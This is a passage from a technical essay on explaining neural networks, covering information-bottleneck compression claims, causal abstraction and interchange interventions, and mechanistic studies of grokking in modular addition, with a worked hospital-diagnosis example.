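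Conklin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.76 across these models between benchmark performance and *preference information*. This is how much information the activations carry about which of two answers to the same prompt raters preferred. It is not a measure of compression, so the correlation is not evidence of how much a model has compressed. Raters often preferred the more correct answer, and a model that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones should do well on benchmarks anyway.

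### What the language-model measurements leave open

The optimality ratio is a poor test of minimal sufficiency. In the hospital's table, the four-cell grouping is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its ratio is 0.405/2, or about 0.20. The coarser two-cell grouping loses some information about the diagnosis, yet its ratio is higher, at 0.39, because the second bit about the patient adds so little information about the diagnosis. No useful grouping of these patients could reach 1, since the diagnosis would then have to determine which cell a patient belongs to.

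This happens because Conklin and colleagues use a simplified bound. They draw the limit of optimal compression as the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), but acknowledge that the true limit for a given data set can lie below it. They could calculate the true limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. We therefore can't tell from a model's distance to the line how far it is from the best representation the data allow.

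Conklin and colleagues also define X much more narrowly than the model's input. In their main comparison, X is the current token, although the activations also depend on all the text before it. A fall in I(X;T) shows that the activations depend less on the current token, but they may have come to depend more on the earlier text. Conklin and colleagues do find that a smaller share of the information in better models is about the single token and a larger share is about its neighbours.

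They also repeated the analysis with sequences of two, three and four tokens. With three or four, information about both the input and the following text fell late in training. Under the original theory, only irrelevant information should be lost. They suggest that the two kinds of information are hard to separate in language, where the text before a given point resembles the text after it. Longer sequences are too rare to count reliably, and even at four tokens some of their estimates lie beyond the bound, which is impossible for the true values.

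The pattern isn't universal among language models either. OLMo2 32B compressed like the 7B model, but the version with about one billion parameters drifted slowly away from the bound after its fitting phase. Conklin and colleagues think that small models may lack the capacity to compress such complex data. Pythia 6.9B, an older model trained on far less text, was still taking in information late in its training, which they interpret as a sign that it needed more. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and together they make the theory harder to refute, because a model that fails to compress may be too small or undertrained.

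### How binning can produce compression

Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged the original experiment in 2018 by changing the units. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), the networks with tanh units compressed their input and those with ReLU units did not, yet the ReLU networks still generalized well. ReLU is the rule that the hospital's network uses, max(0, sum).

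Whether a network appears to compress its input can depend on whether its units use tanh or ReLU. Suppose four patients produce weighted sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Tanh turns these into 0.20, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66, which fall into four different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. The bin identifies the patient, so it contains 2 bits of information. If training makes the weights ten times as large, the sums become 2, 4, 6 and 8, and tanh turns them all into numbers between 0.96 and 1. All four patients now share the last bin, so the estimate drops to 0 bits, even though the activations still differ and enough decimal places would distinguish the patients. A ReLU unit would output 2, 4, 6 and 8, which still fall into four different bins, so the estimate would stay at 2 bits.

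The true mutual information didn't change at all in this example. In a network without randomness, the input fixes every activation. If two different records never produce exactly the same activations in a layer, the layer identifies the record, and I(X;T) equals the full information in the record before, during and after training. For inputs that can vary continuously, such as an exact blood sugar level, the value is typically infinite, because each further decimal place of an activation reveals more about the input. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues made this point in 2019, and it means that compression in the strict sense often can't happen. (ReLU units can lose information by turning different negative sums into the same zero, but nothing guarantees that the lost information is irrelevant.)

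Defenders of the theory can reply that differences in the twentieth decimal place of an activation don't matter. If later layers or small disturbances blur activations that lie close together, a measure with limited precision is more relevant than the exact one. Goldfeld and colleagues made the amount of information finite by adding random noise to the units, and saw it fall during training as the activations for each class moved closer together. The result depends on the amount of noise, just as the binned estimate depends on the width of the bins.

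Some later findings conflicted with Saxe's. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress too, if the inputs contain both relevant and irrelevant information. Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues later used another estimator and found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network. Bernhard Geiger reviewed this literature in 2022 and concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. Binned estimates in particular measure how tightly the activations cluster, a geometric property that researchers had reported as an informational one.

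### Whether networks discard information

Westphal and colleagues tried to preserve the idea of a compression phase by changing the quantity that has to shrink. Their *generalized information bottleneck* is based on *synergy*, the information that several inputs provide only in combination. For example, if a patient is at risk when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all patients, then knowing about one gene doesn't help predict the risk, but knowing about both is enough to predict it exactly. The new complexity term averages the information that each input alone, and all the other inputs together, provide about the network's output, with extra weight on outputs that go with the correct label. This term fell late in training for all five kinds of unit they tried, whereas the original one fell only for tanh.

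This finding differs from the one in dispute. The new term compares inputs with outputs and doesn't involve the hidden layers, so it can't show that a layer has discarded anything. Westphal and colleagues prove that their objective is at least as large as the original one if the network predicts perfectly. In that case, though, the output equals the label, so the new complexity term depends only on the data. Their main results still rely on binning, although they report similar results with another estimator.

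Spiridonov and colleagues avoided mutual information and asked how well someone can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They examined nine image networks. A layer in such a network applies the same small filters to one patch of its input after another, so the researchers sampled patches, passed them through the layer and trained a linear decoder to recover them. They define recoverability as the share of the patches' variance that the decoder gets right on new images:

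R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that read only one position at a time. In the other two, it was 0.66 and 0.79 in the last layer. So a simple decoder can recover much less from most late layers than from early ones.

But training was not clearly responsible for the loss. Spiridonov and colleagues ran the same test on layers with random weights and found that trained weights made the input easier to recover in some architectures and harder in others. A more consistent predictor was the number of independent ways the patches could vary compared with the number of values the layer could output for each patch. A layer with too few outputs to capture that variation will lose some of it whether or not it is trained. But when they trained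 a layer of the same width to make its input recoverable, it nearly always did better than both the original trained layer and the random one, so width alone doesn't explain all of the loss.

Their test also has limits. It concerns each layer's own input, which for a late layer has already been processed by many earlier layers. A decoder may also fail because it is too simple, and larger decoders did recover more from layers with a real bottleneck.

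Whether networks compress their input depends on what counts as losing information. Many networks need not lose any at full precision, but many layers lose a good deal at limited precision or when read with a simple decoder. OLMo2 7B also revealed less about the current token as it trained. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that gradient descent generally makes deep networks discard information irrelevant to their task.

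### Whether compressed networks do better on new data

The ReLU networks in Saxe's experiment generalized without a measured compression phase. Reversible networks are a more direct counterexample. They use layers whose input can be calculated from their output, so those layers can't discard information. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, note that such networks generalize as well as the best other networks. A network can therefore do well on new data without discarding information in most of its layers.

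Compression could still make generalization more likely. To test this, Adilova and colleagues, including Geiger, trained about 500 networks with built-in randomness, which made the mutual information finite and let them estimate it without bins. In one group, each network learned how much noise to add to its representation, while the researchers set the weight β in the training objective. The other group used a form of *dropout*, which multiplies activations by random factors. For each trained network, they compared how much information the representation contained about the input with how tightly the representations of each class clustered.

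They found that, among the networks with learned noise, those that kept less information had looser clusters. They had expected the reverse from earlier work. The correlation between information and looseness was −0.75 on the training data and −0.83 on new data. A network can lower mutual information by moving similar patients closer together or by adding so much noise that patients blur into each other. Both make the representation less informative about individual patients, but only the first produces tight clusters.

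The correlation between the two measures wasn't stable in the dropout networks. It was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three sets that differed in the task or in a training setting. Neither measure correlated more than very weakly with accuracy in the dropout group. Adilova and colleagues suspect that some third factor, perhaps how well the networks generalize, influences both measures, and they warn against judging networks by either one alone.

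The correlation of 0.52 in language models points the other way, but it is a correlation with benchmarks that measure how capable a model is, and a more capable model need not have a smaller gap between its performance on old and new data. Language models also often see each training text only once, so memorization is less of a risk for them than for the hospital's network, which goes through the same patients many times. The ratio's correlation with how well models follow precise instructions was only 0.07. The ratio has some value as an indicator of general ability in language models, but nobody has shown that, across different kinds of networks, those with less information about the input generalize better.

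### Whether compression is the cause

Even a reliable correlation between compression and performance would not show that one causes the other. The 47 language models differ in size, training data and methods. Better data could both improve a model's answers and change the information its activations contain about the current token, without either change causing the other. To test for causation, researchers would have to vary how much otherwise similar networks compress their input and see which perform better.

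Adilova and colleagues did something close to this when they varied β. Networks under less pressure to compress kept more information and were more accurate on both the training data and new data. The gap between the two accuracies also tended to be slightly wider (correlation 0.21). Compression may therefore have slightly reduced overfitting while making the networks less accurate overall. Many of the networks under strong pressure had not learned the task well, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from moderate compression.

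Another problem with the argument from compression to generalization is that a network that has memorized its training set can look highly compressed. Hassan Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues described an encoder (the part of a network that turns an input into a representation) that does this. In the hospital example, such an encoder would store all 10,000 training records with their diagnoses. It would output 1 for a stored record of a patient with diabetes and 0 for any other record, stored or new. The representation keeps at most one bit about each patient and predicts the training diagnoses perfectly, so it is close to ideal by the bottleneck's standard, even though it misses every new patient with diabetes.

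The bottleneck measures what passes through the encoder and overlooks what the encoder itself has stored. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues corrected this in 2023 by adding a term for how much the encoder depends on the training data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, show where such a term comes from. Let Xᵐ stand for the m training inputs, Tᵐ for their representations and φ for the learned encoder. Then

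I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ;Tᵐ | φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ)

The first term on the right is the old measure, with the encoder held fixed. The second is how much information the encoder contains about the training inputs. For the memorizing encoder, the first term is small and the second is huge.

With the added term, Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. Yang and colleagues call this the first rigorous guarantee of generalization based on the bottleneck. The guarantee applies when the representation contains little information about the input and the encoder has also stored little about the training set. Reversible networks that generalize well don't contradict it, because it doesn't imply that networks outside these conditions generalize badly. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) derives other limits, which depend on the scale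 of the loss function and characteristics of the data as well as on information loss from irreversible layers.

The correction moves attention from the representation to the weights. If it takes L(θ) bits to write down the weights θ in some code, the encoder can't contain more information than that on average:

I(Xᵐ;φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ E[L(θ)]

Yang and colleagues estimate the description length without writing down any weights. If Alice wants to send Bob the diagnoses of the training patients, whose records he already has, they first agree on a network and a training procedure. Alice sends the first batch of diagnoses, and both train the network on it. She then encodes the next batch with the network's predictions, using fewer bits for diagnoses to which the network gave higher probability. They retrain with the new batch included and repeat until she has sent all the diagnoses. The *regret* is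 the number of bits the whole message took minus the number it would have taken if they had used the final network from the start.

Suppose someone assigns diagnoses to the 10,000 patients by tossing a coin. Earlier patients don't help predict the next one, so each diagnosis takes at least one bit to encode on average. If the final network has memorized them all, it could encode them in almost no bits, so the regret is about 10,000 bits or more. If the diagnoses follow a simple pattern, the network learns it after a few batches and the regret stays low. Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. On two standard sets of small images, the regret's correlations with the generalization error were above 0.9.

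That correlation is far higher than any reported here between compressed representations and generalization, but the regret and test performance are related by construction. To calculate the regret, Alice and Bob repeatedly test the network on patients it hasn't trained on yet. A network that does badly on each new batch will have a high regret and will usually do badly on the test patients too. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a short description causes good generalization. The regret is still useful because it needs no separate test set.

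The proofs do show that if a network has stored little about its particular training patients, it can't do much worse on new patients from the same population than on those it trained on. Whether this explains the success of ordinary networks is still open, because nobody has shown that they generally meet the condition closely enough. A network can also have a short description without discarding irrelevant parts of its input, since a layer that copied the record unchanged would be very easy to describe.

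### How much of Räz's account depends on the experiments

Räz concluded that the bottleneck gives weaker insight than Salmon's statistical relevance. Part of this conclusion holds whether or not experiments show that networks compress their input. Salmon's partition includes every distinction that changes the probability of the outcome, but with β at 50, the bottleneck's best grouping in the hospital's table puts patients with risks of 0.9 and 0.8 in the same cell, so it can't explain why their risks differ. A different β would give a different grouping, and nobody knows which value, if any, describes a particular network.

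Räz's application to deep networks is more vulnerable to evidence against compression, because it assumes that training leads them to solve the bottleneck problem. If a layer gives every record its own pattern of activations, it is a sufficient statistic only because it keeps everything, and it is far from minimal. Räz's theorem about homogeneous partitions would still be true, and the partition would still describe which differences between patients matter for predicting diabetes, but it would no longer describe which differences the layer keeps.

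The final score is less of a problem, because an accurate score is close to minimal sufficient whether or not any hidden layer compresses. For the hidden layers, a researcher has to decide which activation patterns count as the same. Bins, noise and simple decoders each apply a standard from outside the network. The researcher could instead take the standard from the network itself, and treat two patterns as the same if the later layers turn them into nearly the same score. That requires studying what the later layers do with those patterns.

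## Explaining by causes and mechanisms

A researcher can find out what the later layers do with a pattern of activations by changing the pattern and running those layers again. On the causal-mechanistic view, a description of a network explains its behaviour only if it correctly predicts the results of such experiments. The view draws on Woodward's account of causal explanation and on a theory of mechanisms that developed from the study of biology, both from the philosophy of science.

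### What would have happened otherwise

In 1987 Woodward objected that Salmon's partition gives people good odds rather than an explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that to explain an outcome, we have to know how it would have differed if the factors we cite had been different. A patient's weight helps explain her high risk of diabetes if her risk would have been lower at a lower weight. The relation between the two doesn't need to be a law of nature, and only has to hold for some range of changes. A wider range makes the explanation deeper.

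Woodward requires the change in X to be an *intervention*, which must replace whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the needle, and it doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position doesn't cause storms. This experiment works even if nobody has measured the air pressure, which Salmon would have to add to the measured factors before he could reach the same conclusion.

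Clean interventions are easy in a neural network but hard in medicine, where a drug that lowers blood sugar may also change a patient's weight, and doctors may give it mostly to the sickest patients. When a researcher overwrites an activation in a network, earlier layers no longer influence it, the change affects only later layers, and the researcher's choice of value does not depend on the patient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible.

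Running a network involves causes and effects, even if a network is a mathematical function and functions don't cause anything. The hospital's computer calculates the network's first layer, stores the result and uses it to calculate the second. Changing a stored number changes what the computer calculates from it, which is enough to make that number a cause on Woodward's account.

### Parts, activities and organization

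A doctor may know that a drug lowers blood sugar without knowing how. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that biologists answer such questions by describing mechanisms. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition. When a signal reaches the end of a nerve cell, for example, channels open and calcium flows in. Small sacs then fuse with the cell's outer membrane and release a chemical, which binds to receptors on the next cell. The organization matters as much as the parts, because the same molecules stirred in a test tube would not transmit a signal.

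The parts of a network are its units, layers and directions in activation space, and its weights connect them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats a network as a graph and defines a *circuit* as a subgraph that carries out a coherent computation.

Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist may treat a cell's firing as a simple step in one explanation, and in another explain that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue that neither level is more mechanistic than the other, and that which level to use depends on what researchers want to predict or control.

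### Matching a network to an algorithm

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from its direct causes. The hospital's network already has this form:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)
score = σ(w₃·h₂ + b₃)

Here σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. To intervene on the second layer, a researcher replaces its equation with h₂ = v, for some chosen v, and calculates the score from there. Scientists usually have to infer the equations from data, but they know a network's equations exactly. They still need a much smaller causal model that predicts the same effects of interventions.

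Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory of *causal abstraction* to say when a small model does this. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a + b + c. It might first calculate S = a + b and then add c, or it might first calculate T = b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so nobody can tell them apart by their answers. Researchers can test the first hypothesis with an *interchange intervention*:

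1. They choose a set of activations H that might hold S.
2. They run the network on a *source* input, say 4 + 5 + 7, and record H. If the hypothesis is right, H now holds 9.
3. They run the network on a *base* input, say 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite H with the recorded values.
4. They let the later layers finish and compare the output with what the algorithm gives when S is set to 9, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

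An output of 13 would suggest that H holds T instead, since T is 12 for the source and 1 + 12 = 13. If the output were 16, H would already contain the source's complete answer, and if it stayed at 6, the swap would have had no effect. In general, the network N and the algorithm A have to agree for every base and every source:

N(base; H ← H(source)) = A(base; S ← S(source))

If this holds for all the algorithm's variables, including swaps of several at once, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Three single-digit numbers give a million pairs of base and source, so researchers usually test a sample and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree. A low share may only mean that they looked for S in the wrong place, and even when the share is high, a different algorithm might do as well.

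The test requires more than matching outputs, which could be checked without any swaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction. They call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations at each layer.

### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list four conditions for explanations in mechanistic interpretability. An explanation must be *model-level*, meaning it explains the network itself and not the software around it, such as a program that picks words using a language model's probabilities. It must be *ontic*, meaning the things it refers to exist in the network. A rule of thumb that predicts scores but corresponds to nothing inside the network doesn't qualify. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing every step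 from input to output. And it must be *falsifiable*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take to mean that it yields testable predictions.

A minimal sufficient statistic can easily meet two of these conditions. It can describe the network alone, and anyone could refute it by finding two inputs in the same cell that the network treats differently. It is ontic only if some layer groups inputs that way. It isn't causal-mechanistic, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with Salmon's statistical relevance. But they use the four conditions to define a field of research and don't claim that explanations outside it are useless.

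### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked for such a mechanism in a small *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has *attention* layers, which move information between positions in the input, and layers of simple units like those in the hospital's network. This one had a single attention layer followed by 512 units. Its input was two numbers a and b between 0 and 112, and its task was to output their sum modulo 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The network calculates a score, or *logit*, for each of the 113 possible answers c and outputs the c with the highest score.

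Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network does the addition by rotating around a circle. It first turns each number into a sine and a cosine:

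a → cos(w_k·a), sin(w_k·a), where w_k = 2πk/113

These are the coordinates of a point on a clock face with 113 hours, where adding 1 to a moves the hand forward by k hours. The network uses five such clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the two numbers in the way given by two school identities. If α = w_k·a and β = w_k·b are the angles for the two numbers, then

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
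sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

The angles add up to w_k(a+b), so the hand now points to a + b, and it has wrapped around if the sum exceeded 112. For each possible answer c, with the angle γ = w_k·c, the network calculates cos(w_k(a+b−c)) by a third identity:

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) · cos γ + sin(α + β) · sin γ

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this step to winding the clock back from a + b by every possible c. Finally, the network takes a weighted sum of the results from the five clocks.

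The score is highest for the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. This angle is 2πk(a + b − c)/113, so k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c, which makes c equal to a + b modulo 113.

We can check this by adding 3 and 5 modulo 7, where the answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 becomes (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give a cosine of 0.901·0.223 + 0.434·0.975 = 0.623 and a sine of −0.434·0.223 + 0.901·0.975 = 0.782. This is the point for 1 on a clock with seven hours. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

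| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The table also shows why several clocks are better than one. With k = 1, the wrong answers 0 and 2 get 62% of the right answer's score, but with both clocks they get only 20%. With 113 hours, a single clock separates the answers even less, because the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. If the network's five clocks had equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

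### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of a constant and waves with 56 frequencies. In the weights that turn the input numbers into activations, only six frequencies had non-negligible strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the map from the 512 units to the scores, which could have had up to 113 independent directions.

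They then measured the activations along these ten directions. If the explanation is right, each activation should be proportional to cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)). These functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores.

Next, they removed parts of the computation, which researchers call *ablation*. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so what the explanation leaves out was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the activations and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

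These results are very strong evidence that the network uses the five frequencies and reads its answer from the ten directions. They are weaker evidence about how the network combines a and b between those two steps. An interchange intervention could test the account more precisely than removing a frequency. For example, a researcher could run the network on 3 + 5 but replace its two values for k = 14 with those from 20 + 30. If the five frequencies have equal weights, the score for 8 should fall from 5 to 4.29, and the network should still answer 8.

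Later research has focused on the step in between. A unit of the kind used in the hospital's network cannot multiply two numbers directly, so something has to replace the products in the identities. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained simpler networks, without attention, on addition modulo 23. They found that each hidden unit adds two waves of a single frequency, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with a shift φ that varies from unit to unit. For their mathematical analysis, they let the unit square this sum instead of cutting off negative values. The square contains the product of the two waves:

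2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a−b))

The unit's outgoing weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), a wave with twice the shift. If the units' shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the terms that still depend on φ cancel when the network sums the units. The products then leave only ½·cos(w(a+b−c)), the cosine that peaks at the right answer. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy units.

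But the square also contains the square of each separate wave, which leaves the terms ¼·cos(w(2a−c)) and ¼·cos(w(2b−c)). The scores therefore also have peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the one at a + b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, these false peaks are at 6 and 3. This is why He and colleagues describe the network's output as approximating a *flawed* indicator of the right answer.

### The same network described by its sufficient statistic

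The statistical explanation of the network is much shorter. If all 12,769 pairs are equally common, identifying a pair takes log₂ 12,769 = 13.64 bits. The target depends only on the sum modulo 113, so that sum is a sufficient statistic. It is also minimal, because two pairs with different sums have different answers. It divides the pairs into 113 classes of 113 and keeps 6.82 of the 13.64 bits.

This is close to an ideal case for the statistical view. The classes are exact, so we don't have to merge groups with slightly different probabilities, and we can describe each class in a few words. The explanation also shows why the network gives 8 for both 3 + 5 and 100 + 21, and why the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

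However, the partition would be the same for any network that gets every sum right, including one that had memorized all 12,769 answers. In Marr's terms, it describes what the network computes but not the algorithm it uses. It also omits how the classes are arranged relative to one another. According to a theory called *neural collapse*, a classifier trained for long enough places its classes at equal distances apart, which takes 112 dimensions for 113 classes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition instead arrange them around a circle in two dimensions. Both arrangements give the same partition, but only the circle allows the network to add by rotating.

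### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that even networks that add on a circle can do it in different ways. They used the name *clock* for the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described. They compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply. In the other, attention gave every position the same weight, so it could only average the two numbers.

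The averaging network cannot use the clock's identities in the attention layer. According to Zhong and colleagues, it works with the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore has to find the line closest to the midpoint, much like finding the slice of a pizza on which a piece of pepperoni lies. It needs only absolute values for this, which two simple units can calculate, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and this doubles the angle from (a+b)/2 to a + b. The resulting scores are approximately

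|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle, and the second is the clock's score. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. The clock gives this answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. If a and b are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre and all the pizza's scores are close to zero.

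In the averaging network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network's input. The averaging network then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between a and b. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with six. On the three added circles, pairs of numbers that had been almost opposite lie close together. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with just three circles.

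In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two different algorithms. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at all the units for one frequency together. In both networks, the units' inputs formed a filled disc, the shape expected from the pizza. The supposed clock network also responded most strongly to numbers close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as typical of the pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types of attention produced almost indistinguishable results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

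If they are right, part of Nanda and colleagues' account of the mechanism needs correcting. The five frequencies and the final step would remain, but the network would combine a and b differently from how Zhong and colleagues assumed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and argues that both networks carry out one abstract algorithm despite differences in detail. Researchers who agree on this could still count one mechanism or two, depending on how much detail they include.

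The sufficient statistic is the same for every correct network, so it cannot settle this dispute. Applying Räz's approach to the hidden layers can distinguish the two procedures, because they keep different amounts of information about the inputs. With 113 numbers, an ideal clock keeps only the 6.82 bits about the sum once it has combined a and b. An ideal pizza's midpoint keeps 12.6 of the 13.64 bits, because it determines both numbers and loses only their order. But knowing how much information a layer keeps doesn't show how the network gets from one layer to the next.

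### What the mechanism adds

Knowing the mechanism lets researchers predict differences in error rates that do not follow from the sufficient statistic, which here is the sum. Suppose researchers add increasing random noise to the activations of a network that adds modulo 7 using the pizza algorithm with a single circle. The network should start to fail on 2 + 6 well before it fails on 4 + 4, although both pairs have the same sum modulo 7. If it works by squaring, as in He and colleagues' analysis, it should also give the wrong answers 2a and 2b for inputs a and b more often than other wrong answers.

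A mechanism can also show which changes would break the network, but knowing the algorithm alone may not be enough. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied how the training signal was distributed among the 256 units in the first layer. A standard method concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 units, compared with 254 when every unit received a signal of the same size. The networks all used the same sines and cosines, and their test accuracy differed by only two percentage points. But those that spread the computation more widely were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random, while the concentrated ones later learned subtraction about twice as fast. Predicting such effects requires knowing which units carry out the algorithm as well as what the algorithm is.

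Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to study grokking. At many points during training, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores and measured the loss. This loss began to fall long before the unmodified network improved on new pairs, so the network was building its general method while it still relied on memorized answers. Training included *weight decay*, which steadily pushes weights towards zero, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Once the general method was in place, weight decay removed the memorized answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok. For this one task, the mechanism helps explain why the network generalizes, which the evidence on compression did not settle for networks in general.

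Knowing the mechanism for one task can help researchers find the mechanism for another. Researchers had believed that networks multiply numbers modulo a prime by a different and less understandable method than they use for addition, because the weights used almost all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the waves chosen to describe the weights. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime can be reduced to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The paper used waves in the exponents to describe the weights of a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, and only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network had turned multiplication into addition.

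Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. They also knew from the start that the network was adding numbers, so they knew what its sufficient statistic had to be. Nobody knows the sufficient statistic for the hospital's network. Williams and colleagues note that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a careful description of the behaviour to explain. A statistical account of which patients the network treats alike could provide that description, even if it explains much less than the mechanism would.

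## Whether what can be read from a representation is what the network uses

Suppose the hospital stores each patient's last blood sugar result twice, once from the laboratory and once from the doctor's notes, and the two entries agree in every record. A very small network copies the laboratory entry x₁ into one hidden unit and the doctor's entry x₂ into another, but computes its score from the first unit only:

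A = x₁, B = x₂, score = σ(4A − 2)

A probe on either unit identifies the patients with high blood sugar without error. The two units have the same mutual information with the diagnosis, so they are equally good as statistics. But if a researcher sets A to 0 for a patient with high blood sugar, the score drops from 0.88 to 0.12, whereas setting B to 0 leaves it unchanged. No probe trained on these records could have revealed this difference, because A and B match in every record. The difference would matter at a hospital where laboratory entries are often missing, because the network would give low scores to patients with diabetes even though B still records their high blood sugar.

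A network may ignore information that a probe can read, and it may use information that a layer stores in a format too complex for the probe to read.

### Information and its format

Mutual information is the same in any format. If g is a transformation that someone could undo, then

I(g(T);Y) = I(T;Y)

because anyone who knows g(T) can work out T. An encrypted copy of a layer's activations therefore contains as much information about the diagnosis as the original. It also groups the patients in the same way, so if the original is a minimal sufficient statistic, the copy is one too, and Räz's account doesn't distinguish between them. Yet a simple probe could read the original and make nothing of the copy, and the same may go for the network's next layer.

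Encryption is an extreme case, but the same problem arises with just two genes. In the earlier example, a patient is at risk when exactly one of them is active. Suppose one layer stores the two genes as (a, b), and another stores (a, r), where r is 1 if exactly one gene is active. Each pair determines the other, so both contain the full bit of information about the risk. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, is always right given (a, r) but does no better than guessing given (a, b). Any weight on a that improves predictions for patients whose gene b is inactive worsens them equally for patients whose gene b is active.

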